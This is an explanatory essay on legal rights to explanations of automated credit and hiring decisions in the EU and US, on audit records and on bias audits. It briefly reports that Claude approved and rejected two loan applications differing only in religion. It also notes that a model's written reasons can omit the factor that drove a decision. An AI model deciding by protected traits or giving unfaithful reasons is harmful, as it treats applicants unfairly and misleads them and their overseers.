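Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them and, when it makes automated decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

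Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitled anyone to an explanation of their own case. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it wouldn't. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and it is part of the GDPR's introductory text, which isn't binding. They thought Article 15 required no more than a general description of how the system works. Selbst and Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

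The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that conclusion. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

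An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to give CK a better answer. The agency added nothing, and the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court, this time in Vienna, where the judges appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert said this included her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

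The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires that much. The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to produce a particular result. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because a person can't easily follow either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

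That suggestion closely resembles counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and Mittelstadt helped propose when they thought the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. An employer that relied solely on a language model to reject someone and sent them the model's written reasons would be taking a risk, because those reasons can leave out a factor that changed the decision. The Court also said that complexity doesn't excuse anyone from the duty to explain. The legal blog Data Protection Report points out that it is still unclear what an operator must provide if even the developers don't fully understand how their model reaches a decision.

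The Court ruled that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation by itself, but a company can still send the formula along with a better explanation. Data Protection Report goes too far when it also reads the judgment as saying that companies should not disclose the algorithm. The example lender's formula fits on one line, and Ana might well find it useful.

### When a score counts as the decision

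CK demanded an explanation from the credit agency, although the phone company had rejected her. An earlier ruling by the same court helps explain why a credit agency can owe an applicant an explanation.

That case, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who couldn't get a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. If the Court had accepted this, the woman might have had nobody to ask, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't have known how the score worked.

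The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee formally signs each rejection.

The same reasoning could well apply to hiring. The managers in the ICO's research who picked from the top of a ranked list and never opened the applications at the bottom were drawing strongly on the ranking. But the SCHUFA case was about credit scores, and the court didn't specify how much weight counts as drawing strongly. If recruiters sometimes overrule the selector, their employer could argue that they don't rely on it enough for Article 22 to apply.

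### Trade secrets and the time it takes

Austrian law generally let companies refuse access to information that would reveal a trade secret. In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

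An applicant may have a right to an explanation and still not see the most important part of it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still can't obtain protected information directly. Data Protection Report doubts that every regulator or court will have the expertise to understand a trade secret about a scoring model, and says it is unclear how a company could appeal an order to disclose one.

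The expert wanted CK to see other people's scores, but those would have to go through the same process. Without them, she can check that the agency holds the right data about her, but she can do little to check whether its explanation is true.

The process is also slow. CK won her first court case in October 2019, and the European ruling came more than five years later. That ruling didn't settle her case, because the Court only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. The ruling will probably help later applicants much more than it helped CK.

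### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person plays a real part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when an operator makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if the output is only one factor the operator considers. The Act's list of high-risk systems, Annex III, includes those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help decide who gets a place in education.

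An applicant can ask the operator to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. In many cases, to describe the system's role accurately, the operator would have to say that it ranked the applicant 300th, for example, and that nobody read the application.

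*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Article 86 doesn't give anyone a right to contest a decision or have a person reconsider it. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc, a research programme, expects it to have a limited effect alongside the GDPR. It could still matter a lot to people rejected by a reviewer who looked at the selector's output and made their own decision, since the GDPR's right may not cover them.

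It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But it gives people rights only in relation to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An operator that received a request today could plausibly reply that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system in the legal sense.

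If a high-risk system was on the market before the new rules start, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On a plain reading, an employer that keeps using an old selection system without major changes might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

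Applicants also need to know that an AI system was used before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) of the Act will require operators to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them, but this duty has also been postponed.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must send an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days. The applicant is entitled to this notice even without knowing that a model was involved. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the rejection or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

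The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored or considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of employment" without saying that the applicant's time in the job was too short.

The commentary describes two ways to derive the reasons from a credit score. For each factor, the lender can compare the applicant's points with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

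The two methods can rank the reasons differently. Everyone the example lender approves has low debt and no missed payments. Suppose that among all its applicants, 40% have low debt and 80% have a clean payment history, and that neither makes the other more likely. If the lender divides the joint bonus equally between the two factors, as Shapley's rule does, Ana's shortfalls are:

| Comparison group | Debt | Missed payments |
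|---|---|---|
| Applicants the lender approved | 80 points | 70 points |
| All applicants | 30.4 points | 46.4 points |

In the second row, debt counts for less because most other applicants have high debt too. The order makes little difference to Ana because her notice has room for both reasons. If she had eight problems, though, the choice of method could determine which four the notice listed. For a complicated model, a lender can calculate such shares with Shapley values, as Nair and colleagues propose, but it then faces all the problems of choosing a baseline.

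In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published guidance on applying these rules to complex models. The Bureau said that lenders can't excuse vague or missing reasons by arguing that their models are too complicated to explain. It also warned them against picking the closest item on a standard checklist when that item isn't the true reason. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but lenders must still give specific reasons, whatever the status of this guidance, because the statute and Regulation B require it.

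A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), helps people check their data. If a lender rejects someone partly because of a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. Ana could use her copy to check whether a missed payment on her record was really hers.

### Hiring and the case against Eightfold

No federal law gives rejected job applicants a general right to reasons, but the FCRA applies if an employer uses a *consumer report*, such as a background check from an outside company. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. It must send a second notice after the rejection.

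*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether an AI vendor's assessment of a candidate is a consumer report too. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed the case in a California state court in January 2026. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, they accuse Eightfold of creating "hidden credit reports" on job seekers. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes allegations that the company predicted how well applicants would fit a job, and labeled them with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", before any person reviewed their applications. The plaintiffs say Eightfold did this without the disclosures and consent that the law requires. They are also suing under California's law on investigative consumer reports.

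The case has since moved to federal court. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Eightfold says its software analyses information that people provide themselves, while the plaintiffs allege that it collects data, some of it wrong, from other sources. The source of the data could affect the result, because the FCRA exempts some information about a company's own dealings with a person (*AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*).

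*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open in October. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 that supported applying the FCRA to algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the plaintiffs can't rely on the regulator's current view.

If the plaintiffs won, applicants could see the profile and correct it, for example by adding a job that the software had missed. But the FCRA wouldn't require the employer to explain a rejection, even if the missing job was the reason for it.

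Some states and cities have added their own requirements, mostly that employers tell people they use AI. Illinois has required this since January 2026. New York City's bias-audit law requires employers to notify candidates ten business days before using an automated tool. Advance notice like this might prompt a candidate to ask for another kind of assessment, but it can't explain why they are later rejected.

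California will go further from January 2027, when regulations under its consumer privacy law begin to apply to automated decisions about employment. Applicants will be able to ask a business covered by that law about the system's logic and how it used their information to produce its output about them. This right resembles the European one and has a similar gap, because it covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. California's legislature also passed SB 947, a bill on automated decisions at work, in August 2026. According to Mills, the bill would give workers notices after a decision, but it covers firing and discipline, not hiring.

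In 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious state law on AI decisions. The original text required operators to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal to a person where feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 under heavy pressure to rewrite it, so the 2024 text isn't a reliable guide to what Colorado applicants can claim now.

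### Two notices for Ana

The example lender could write to Ana in two ways. The first gives only reasons:

> We have rejected your loan application. The principal reasons are your level of debt and the missed payments in your credit history.

The second gives a counterfactual:

> We have rejected your loan application. We would have approved it if your debt had been low and your credit history had shown no missed payments. Neither change alone would have been enough.

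Both notices are faithful, and both show Ana which records to check. Suppose she finds that the missed payment belongs to someone else. With the first notice, she could reasonably expect a correction to get her the loan. With the second, she would know that she also had to reduce her debt. If both records are wrong, the second notice gives her a much stronger case, because she can hold the lender to its statement that it would have approved her.

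The first notice, which lists reasons, is better in some other cases. This lender's counterfactuals never mention income, but the list might include it if the lender judged the applicant's income inadequate. The applicant could then notice that the lender had left out their second job.

Neither notice would fully satisfy the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since neither tells Ana that the lender also used her income. Both also describe her records too vaguely. Ana knows that she has some debt, so "your level of debt" won't lead her to suspect that the lender has counted somebody else's loan as hers. A third version could list what the lender recorded:

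> We used three facts about you: your income ($48,000, adequate), your total debt ($31,000, high) and your payment history (one missed payment, in March). We would have approved your application if your debt had been below $15,000 and you had not missed a payment. Neither change alone would have been enough.

If Ana owes only $12,000, she will see the mistake immediately. This version is still short and reveals little more about the formula than the second one, so trade secrecy seems a weak reason to leave out the figures. If a language model read the CV, the operator could list the facts the model extracted, such as the dates of each job, but would find it much harder to say truthfully what change would have altered the outcome.

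Even the third notice doesn't help Ana argue that the rule is bad. If she missed the payment because she was in hospital, the lender's record and arithmetic are still correct. In the EU, Article 22 would let her explain this to a person if the decision was fully automated. An American lender has to tell her its reasons but generally doesn't have to consider her reply.

A rejected loan applicant can't tell from any notice whether the lender would have approved someone with the same finances but a different religion. In one pair of loan applications that differed in this way, Claude approved one and rejected the other.

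### Feeling fairly treated

Employers have a reason to explain rejections even where the law doesn't require it, because explanations can make people think better of the company. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues tested this in *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) with 921 working-age people in Austria. Participants imagined that they had applied to be a senior marketing manager, had a fairly unpleasant experience, such as interview questions that felt too personal, and received a rejection email. In the scenario, either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter interviewed them and chose who advanced to the next round.

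Half of the emails gave no explanation. The other half explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, along with experience in senior management and in the industry. Participants then rated the company from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| | AI, no explanation | AI, explanation | Human, no explanation | Human, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
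| Fair process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Treated well | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Would recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Explanations from the AI significantly raised all four ratings, to about the same level as for a human recruiter who explained nothing, or slightly above it. Explanations from human recruiters raised the ratings less and didn't significantly change how fair the outcome seemed (p = 0.360). Even with explanations, every average stayed below the midpoint of 3.

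Malin and colleagues predicted that explanations would help more when they came from a human. For two of the ratings, fair outcome and being treated well, explanations helped significantly more when they came from the AI. For the other two, they report that the data support the prediction, but this looks like a mistake, because the differences weren't significant and also pointed towards a larger benefit for the AI.

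The explanation gave participants no information about how the AI had reached its decision, including what it had recorded about them, how it had assessed the interview or what would have changed the result. Someone with 20 years of experience might have suspected an error, but most people would have had nothing specific to dispute. Participants also couldn't check whether the explanation was true, so an invented one that sounded equally plausible would presumably have raised the ratings just as much.

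An employer that judged its rejection letters by these ratings could therefore end up with letters that calm people down but give them no grounds for complaint. To test whether a notice helps people challenge a decision, researchers could plant an error in an application file, send participants different notices, and count how many find the error and ask for the right correction. They would need to test longer notices just as carefully as short ones. Data Protection Report mentions a research note on credit decisions from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which people who got more information about how an algorithm worked showed worse judgement on average.

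## Documentation and decision records

Ana can compare a notice with what she knows about her own finances, but she needs the lender's records to check what the lender did. Some records describe the system in general, such as its purpose and test results, while others describe a single decision. An operator with an excellent description of its selector may still be unable to reconstruct what happened to a particular application.

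### Documents about the system

A *model card* is a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2019. A card covers the model's version, its intended uses, the data used to train and test it, and its known limits. It should also break down test results by group, because a model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often about older applicants.

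A model card for a general-purpose language model may not mention hiring at all. An employer that buys a CV screener is often using one company's model inside another company's product, with the employer's own job criteria added. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers separate documentation templates for the data, the model and the application, which suits this arrangement because the model's developer can't describe a screener that someone else built.

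The EU's AI Act asks for much more than a model card. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the vendor of a high-risk system must document, where applicable:

- **Purpose and versions:** what the system is for, and how each version relates to earlier ones.
- **Design:** its general logic, what it optimises for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any models from other companies.
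- **Data:** where the training data came from, and how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned it.
- **Testing:** the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impacts, with dated and signed test reports.
- **Limits:** accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes.
- **Human oversight:** the measures people need to supervise the system, including any that help operators interpret its output.

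The entry on what a system optimises for could be especially revealing. Pymetrics would have to disclose there that its models scored how closely applicants' gameplay resembled that of current employees, which an explanation of a single score could easily leave out. But vendors write this documentation for regulators, and the Act doesn't give rejected applicants a right to read it.

### What vendors and operators must log and keep

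The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record, for example, when each use started and ended and who verified the result. It has no such list for CV screeners. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act, advises choosing what to log according to the system's purpose and risks. A vendor could arguably comply by logging only that its system scored application 4471 at 10:02, which would be of little use to the applicant.

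Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), vendors must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. They must keep logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and the same minimum applies to operators (*EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide*). Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this minimum period.

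Six months is short for anyone who wants to contest a decision, as CK's years in court suggest. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep a loan application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

### A record of one decision

An *audit trail* is the stored record from which someone can reconstruct a decision. Suppose Ben applies to be an internal auditor, and an employer screens his CV with a language model. He worked as an auditor from 2020 to 2024 and joined another firm's audit team in January 2025. A good record might look like this:

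| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| File as received | Two-page PDF with two columns, received 3 March 2026 at 09:12 |
| Text as parsed | Everything except the 2020–2024 job, which the software failed to extract |
| Job criteria | Accounting degree; at least three years of audit work; version 4, set by the employer on 20 February |
| Model version | Developer's name and a dated version number |
| Prompt | Full instructions, including the criteria and the parsed text |
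| Settings | Temperature 1.0; no fixed random seed |
| Output | Reject; 41 out of 100 |
| Stated reason | "One year of audit experience, below the required three." |
| Reviewer's action | Opened the summary at 14:07:10 and confirmed the rejection at 14:07:18, without opening the PDF |
| Later override | 19 March: a second recruiter read the PDF after Ben complained and invited him to interview |

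Comparing the first two entries in this record shows that a job is missing. The criteria show that the employer, not the vendor, asked for three years. The reviewer's entry shows that a person took part, but only for eight seconds and without seeing the CV. The override is a separate entry, so it doesn't erase the original rejection.

If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, Ben's record also needs the other candidates' scores and the cutoff at the time. Otherwise nobody can tell whether he would have been interviewed if the other candidates had scored lower.

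The record doesn't show why the model rejected him, even though the stated reason accurately describes the text the model received. The employer could test whether the missing job was the cause by restoring it to the text and running each version 20 times. If the model rejected the original 19 times and the corrected version 17 times, the missing job made little difference, and something else in the CV or the instructions was probably enough for a rejection.

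The stored prompt makes that test possible, because without it the employer would have to guess what input the model had received. But the record cannot show whether the job really needs three years of audit work.

### Why an exact rerun may be impossible

An auditor who wants to confirm that the model really produced Ben's 41 would ideally run it again and get the same output. Language models make this difficult, partly because most of them choose their words at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next word (or part of a word) a number, z. Software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws one word:

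p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the *temperature*. Suppose the model can only write "reject" or "shortlist", and z is 1 higher for "reject". At a temperature of 1, the model will write "reject" about 73% of the time, so it would shortlist more than a quarter of identical applications. At 0.5, the figure for "reject" is about 88%, and as the temperature approaches 0, it approaches 100%.

A *seed* is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Using the same seed helps reproduce a result, but not every developer lets customers set one. Even at a temperature of 0, rounding differences can change the result. A computer that keeps three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right as 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing.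 When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too.

The system may also have changed. A developer can update the model behind a general name such as "latest" without telling the operator, which is why Ben's record contains a dated version number. The vendor can also change its instructions or parsing software. If the developer has retired the version, an operator that used it over the internet can no longer run it. Operators can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers and keeping copies of the model and the software around it.

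If the developer supplies only a summary of the model's reasoning, the operator also can't feed the original reasoning back to the model to check whether it reaches the same decision.

For most purposes, many approximate reruns are more useful than one exact rerun. Reproducing Ben's score of 41 would show that the record was genuine, but running his CV 20 times would show whether he had been unlucky to score 41. Talenteria's scores varied, so an applicant near the pass mark might have failed by chance.

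### Protecting the record from changes

An employer facing a complaint might edit its records. A *hash function* makes such edits easier to detect by turning a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its *hash*. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern function, constructing another file with the same hash is practically impossible.

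Software can link the entries in a record by including each entry's hash in the next calculation:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash stored with entry n. If someone changes Ben's score from 41 to 61, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as a timestamping service.

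A *digital signature* adds evidence of who made an entry. The reviewer's software signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it was signed with that secret key and that nobody has altered it since. This evidence is much weaker if someone steals the key or if people share a login.

Hashes could also help applicants. If the employer deletes Ben's CV but keeps its hash, he can supply his own copy of the PDF and prove that it is exactly the file he sent.

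These methods protect whatever went into the record, including mistakes. They can't reveal an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start. They also can't make a model's stated reasons faithful. An auditor with signed and hashed copies of Claude's paired loan decisions could verify what reasons Claude gave, but not whether those reasons drove the decisions.

### Mobley v. Workday

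The records of a decision may also be split between the vendor and the operator. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco, shows the trouble this can cause. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He also alleges that its AI features discriminate by race, age and disability. The court hasn't decided whether they do.

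One of these features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it on or off, so whether it affected a particular applicant depends on the employer's settings as well as Workday's software.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let other applicants aged 40 and over join Mobley's age discrimination claim. This group, or *collective*, covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

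The court excluded anyone screened only on criteria the employer alone had chosen. It reasoned that Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet an employer used to sort applicants by age. Whether an applicant is included therefore depends on who set the rule that removed them, and an ordinary rejection email doesn't include that information.

The court thought Workday could probably help find the people affected. Workday hosts the applications and can see which customers have enabled AI features. With a customer's consent, it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. Its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to.

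The plaintiffs lost when they asked for the customers' applicant data itself. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that in May 2026 a magistrate judge found that Workday didn't control this data because it had no legal right to obtain it on demand. The exception for court orders wasn't enough to establish control. Favro, in *AI Governance*, adds that customers could go to court to stop Workday from disclosing their information. Some of the third parties that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday.

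The district judge then sent back one question, whether Workday nonetheless possessed the data because it was stored on Workday's servers. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court answered no in July, because the data sits in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts don't let it access freely.

The May ruling also allowed Workday to withhold its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge held that this didn't oblige it to disclose the tests. Readers of the fact sheet can therefore learn that Workday has tested its products, but not how the products performed.

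More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break it up, arguing that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. The court will hear this request and the plaintiffs' bid for a broader class action on 9 March 2027.

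Workday may well be right that its AI never assessed many of these applicants, but they can't easily check because the relevant records are in accounts they can't open. An employer could avoid some of this trouble by keeping its own dated copy of its settings and criteria, and by buying only from vendors that let it export the complete record of each decision. Strydom advises employers to be able to show which features they turned on, what criteria they set and why. Such records are even more important because the product can change. Workday bought HiredScore, the source of two of the three challenged features, in 2024, after Mobley had sued.

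### England's exam grades in 2020

England's 2020 exam results show that even extensive public documentation can do little for the people affected. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to help award A-levels, which many university offers depend on. On results day, 13 August, Ofqual published a 319-page report with the model's formula, the data sources and tests of alternative methods.

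Teachers had submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Except in small groups, the model ignored the teachers' grades and estimated what share of a school's pupils would get each grade:

P = C + r · (q − p)

C is the share of pupils at the school who got that grade in recent years. The term q is the share predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier exam results, using national data, and p is the equivalent prediction for the school's previous pupils. The last term, r, is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available.

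Suppose 20% of a school's past history pupils got at least an A, and that q is 30%, p is 25% and r is 0.8. The estimate is 20 + 0.8 × (30 − 25), or 24%. In a class of 25, the six highest-ranked pupils would get at least an A, and the seventh would get a B however well she might have done in the exam. (The real procedure had further steps, including a national adjustment of grade boundaries.)

Anyone with the right data could therefore trace the seventh pupil's grade and explain it faithfully. Her teacher ranked her seventh, and the school's past results and intake allowed for six. Many people objected to grades being decided this way. About 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades, and a strong pupil at a school with weak past results could do little about it. Very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be more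 generous.

The appeals process gave pupils little help. They couldn't challenge their teacher's grade or ranking. Their school had to appeal for them, on limited grounds such as a data error or past results that were a poor guide to that year's pupils. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. Two days later, the government and Ofqual abandoned the approach and let pupils have their teacher's grade if it was higher.

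The report helped outside statisticians, who could examine how the model treated small classes without having to infer the method from the results. It was much less useful to the seventh pupil, because her grade depended on her class rank, which she had no right to challenge.

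## Testing and auditing what the selector does

Ofqual published its formula, so outsiders could study it. Most vendors keep theirs private, but outsiders can still learn a lot about a selector by looking at who passes or by sending it test applications and comparing the results.

### Comparing pass rates

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply through the same selector, and it passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%. An *impact ratio* divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

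22.5% / 30% = 0.75

The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.75, below the four-fifths (0.8) guideline. If 12 more women had passed, it would have been exactly 0.8. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the selector tended to pass men and women at equal rates, a gap this large would appear less than 0.1% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants (30 of 100 men and 18 of 80 women passing), the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time.

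The ratio doesn't show what caused the gap. The women may have met fewer of the job requirements, or the selector may have penalised something more common among women, such as a career break.

The ratio also shows little about any one applicant. At the men's rate, 240 women would have passed, 60 more than did. But 620 women failed, and the ratio doesn't show which of them would have passed without the gap. A paired-input test comes closer to showing this for an individual applicant.

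The four-fifths guideline is only a rule of thumb, and it may be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring. These probably include the four-fifths rule. Without it, auditors could still calculate impact ratios, but they would have no official benchmark for them.

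### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and that the employer must publish a summary of the audit.

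Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it still allows an employer to use a tool whose audit finds a ratio of 0.4, though other laws prohibit discrimination. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it could miss two of the three kinds of discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates how many people in each group scored above the median, but employers often use a much higher cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 30/70, or 0.43.

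### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

About 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. But the figures are often unreliable, because 83% of the audits were missing data on some applicants' race or sex, and auditors aren't allowed to guess it.

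Suppose the selector in the first example also assessed 200 people who didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women, the women's rate would be 18% (180/1,000) if none of them passed and 38% (380/1,000) if they all did. With the men's rate still at 30%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, assuming the worst case for each group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

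An audit may also contain little information about the employer that publishes it, because auditors can pool data from several employers and different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide problems in particular jobs, as it would have with pymetrics.

When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data, and the city sets no standards for it. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so applicants can't learn from it how the tool treats them.

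### Compliance and enforcement

Very few employers publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found just 13 audit reports.

It is hard to say how many of the other employers are breaking the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, so when one has published nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is ignoring the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

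In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

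Those 32 companies had published an audit, so the review doesn't show how common violations are among employers that published nothing. DCWP agreed to strengthen its checks but declined to look for violators unless someone complained. This seems like a serious gap, since applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about.

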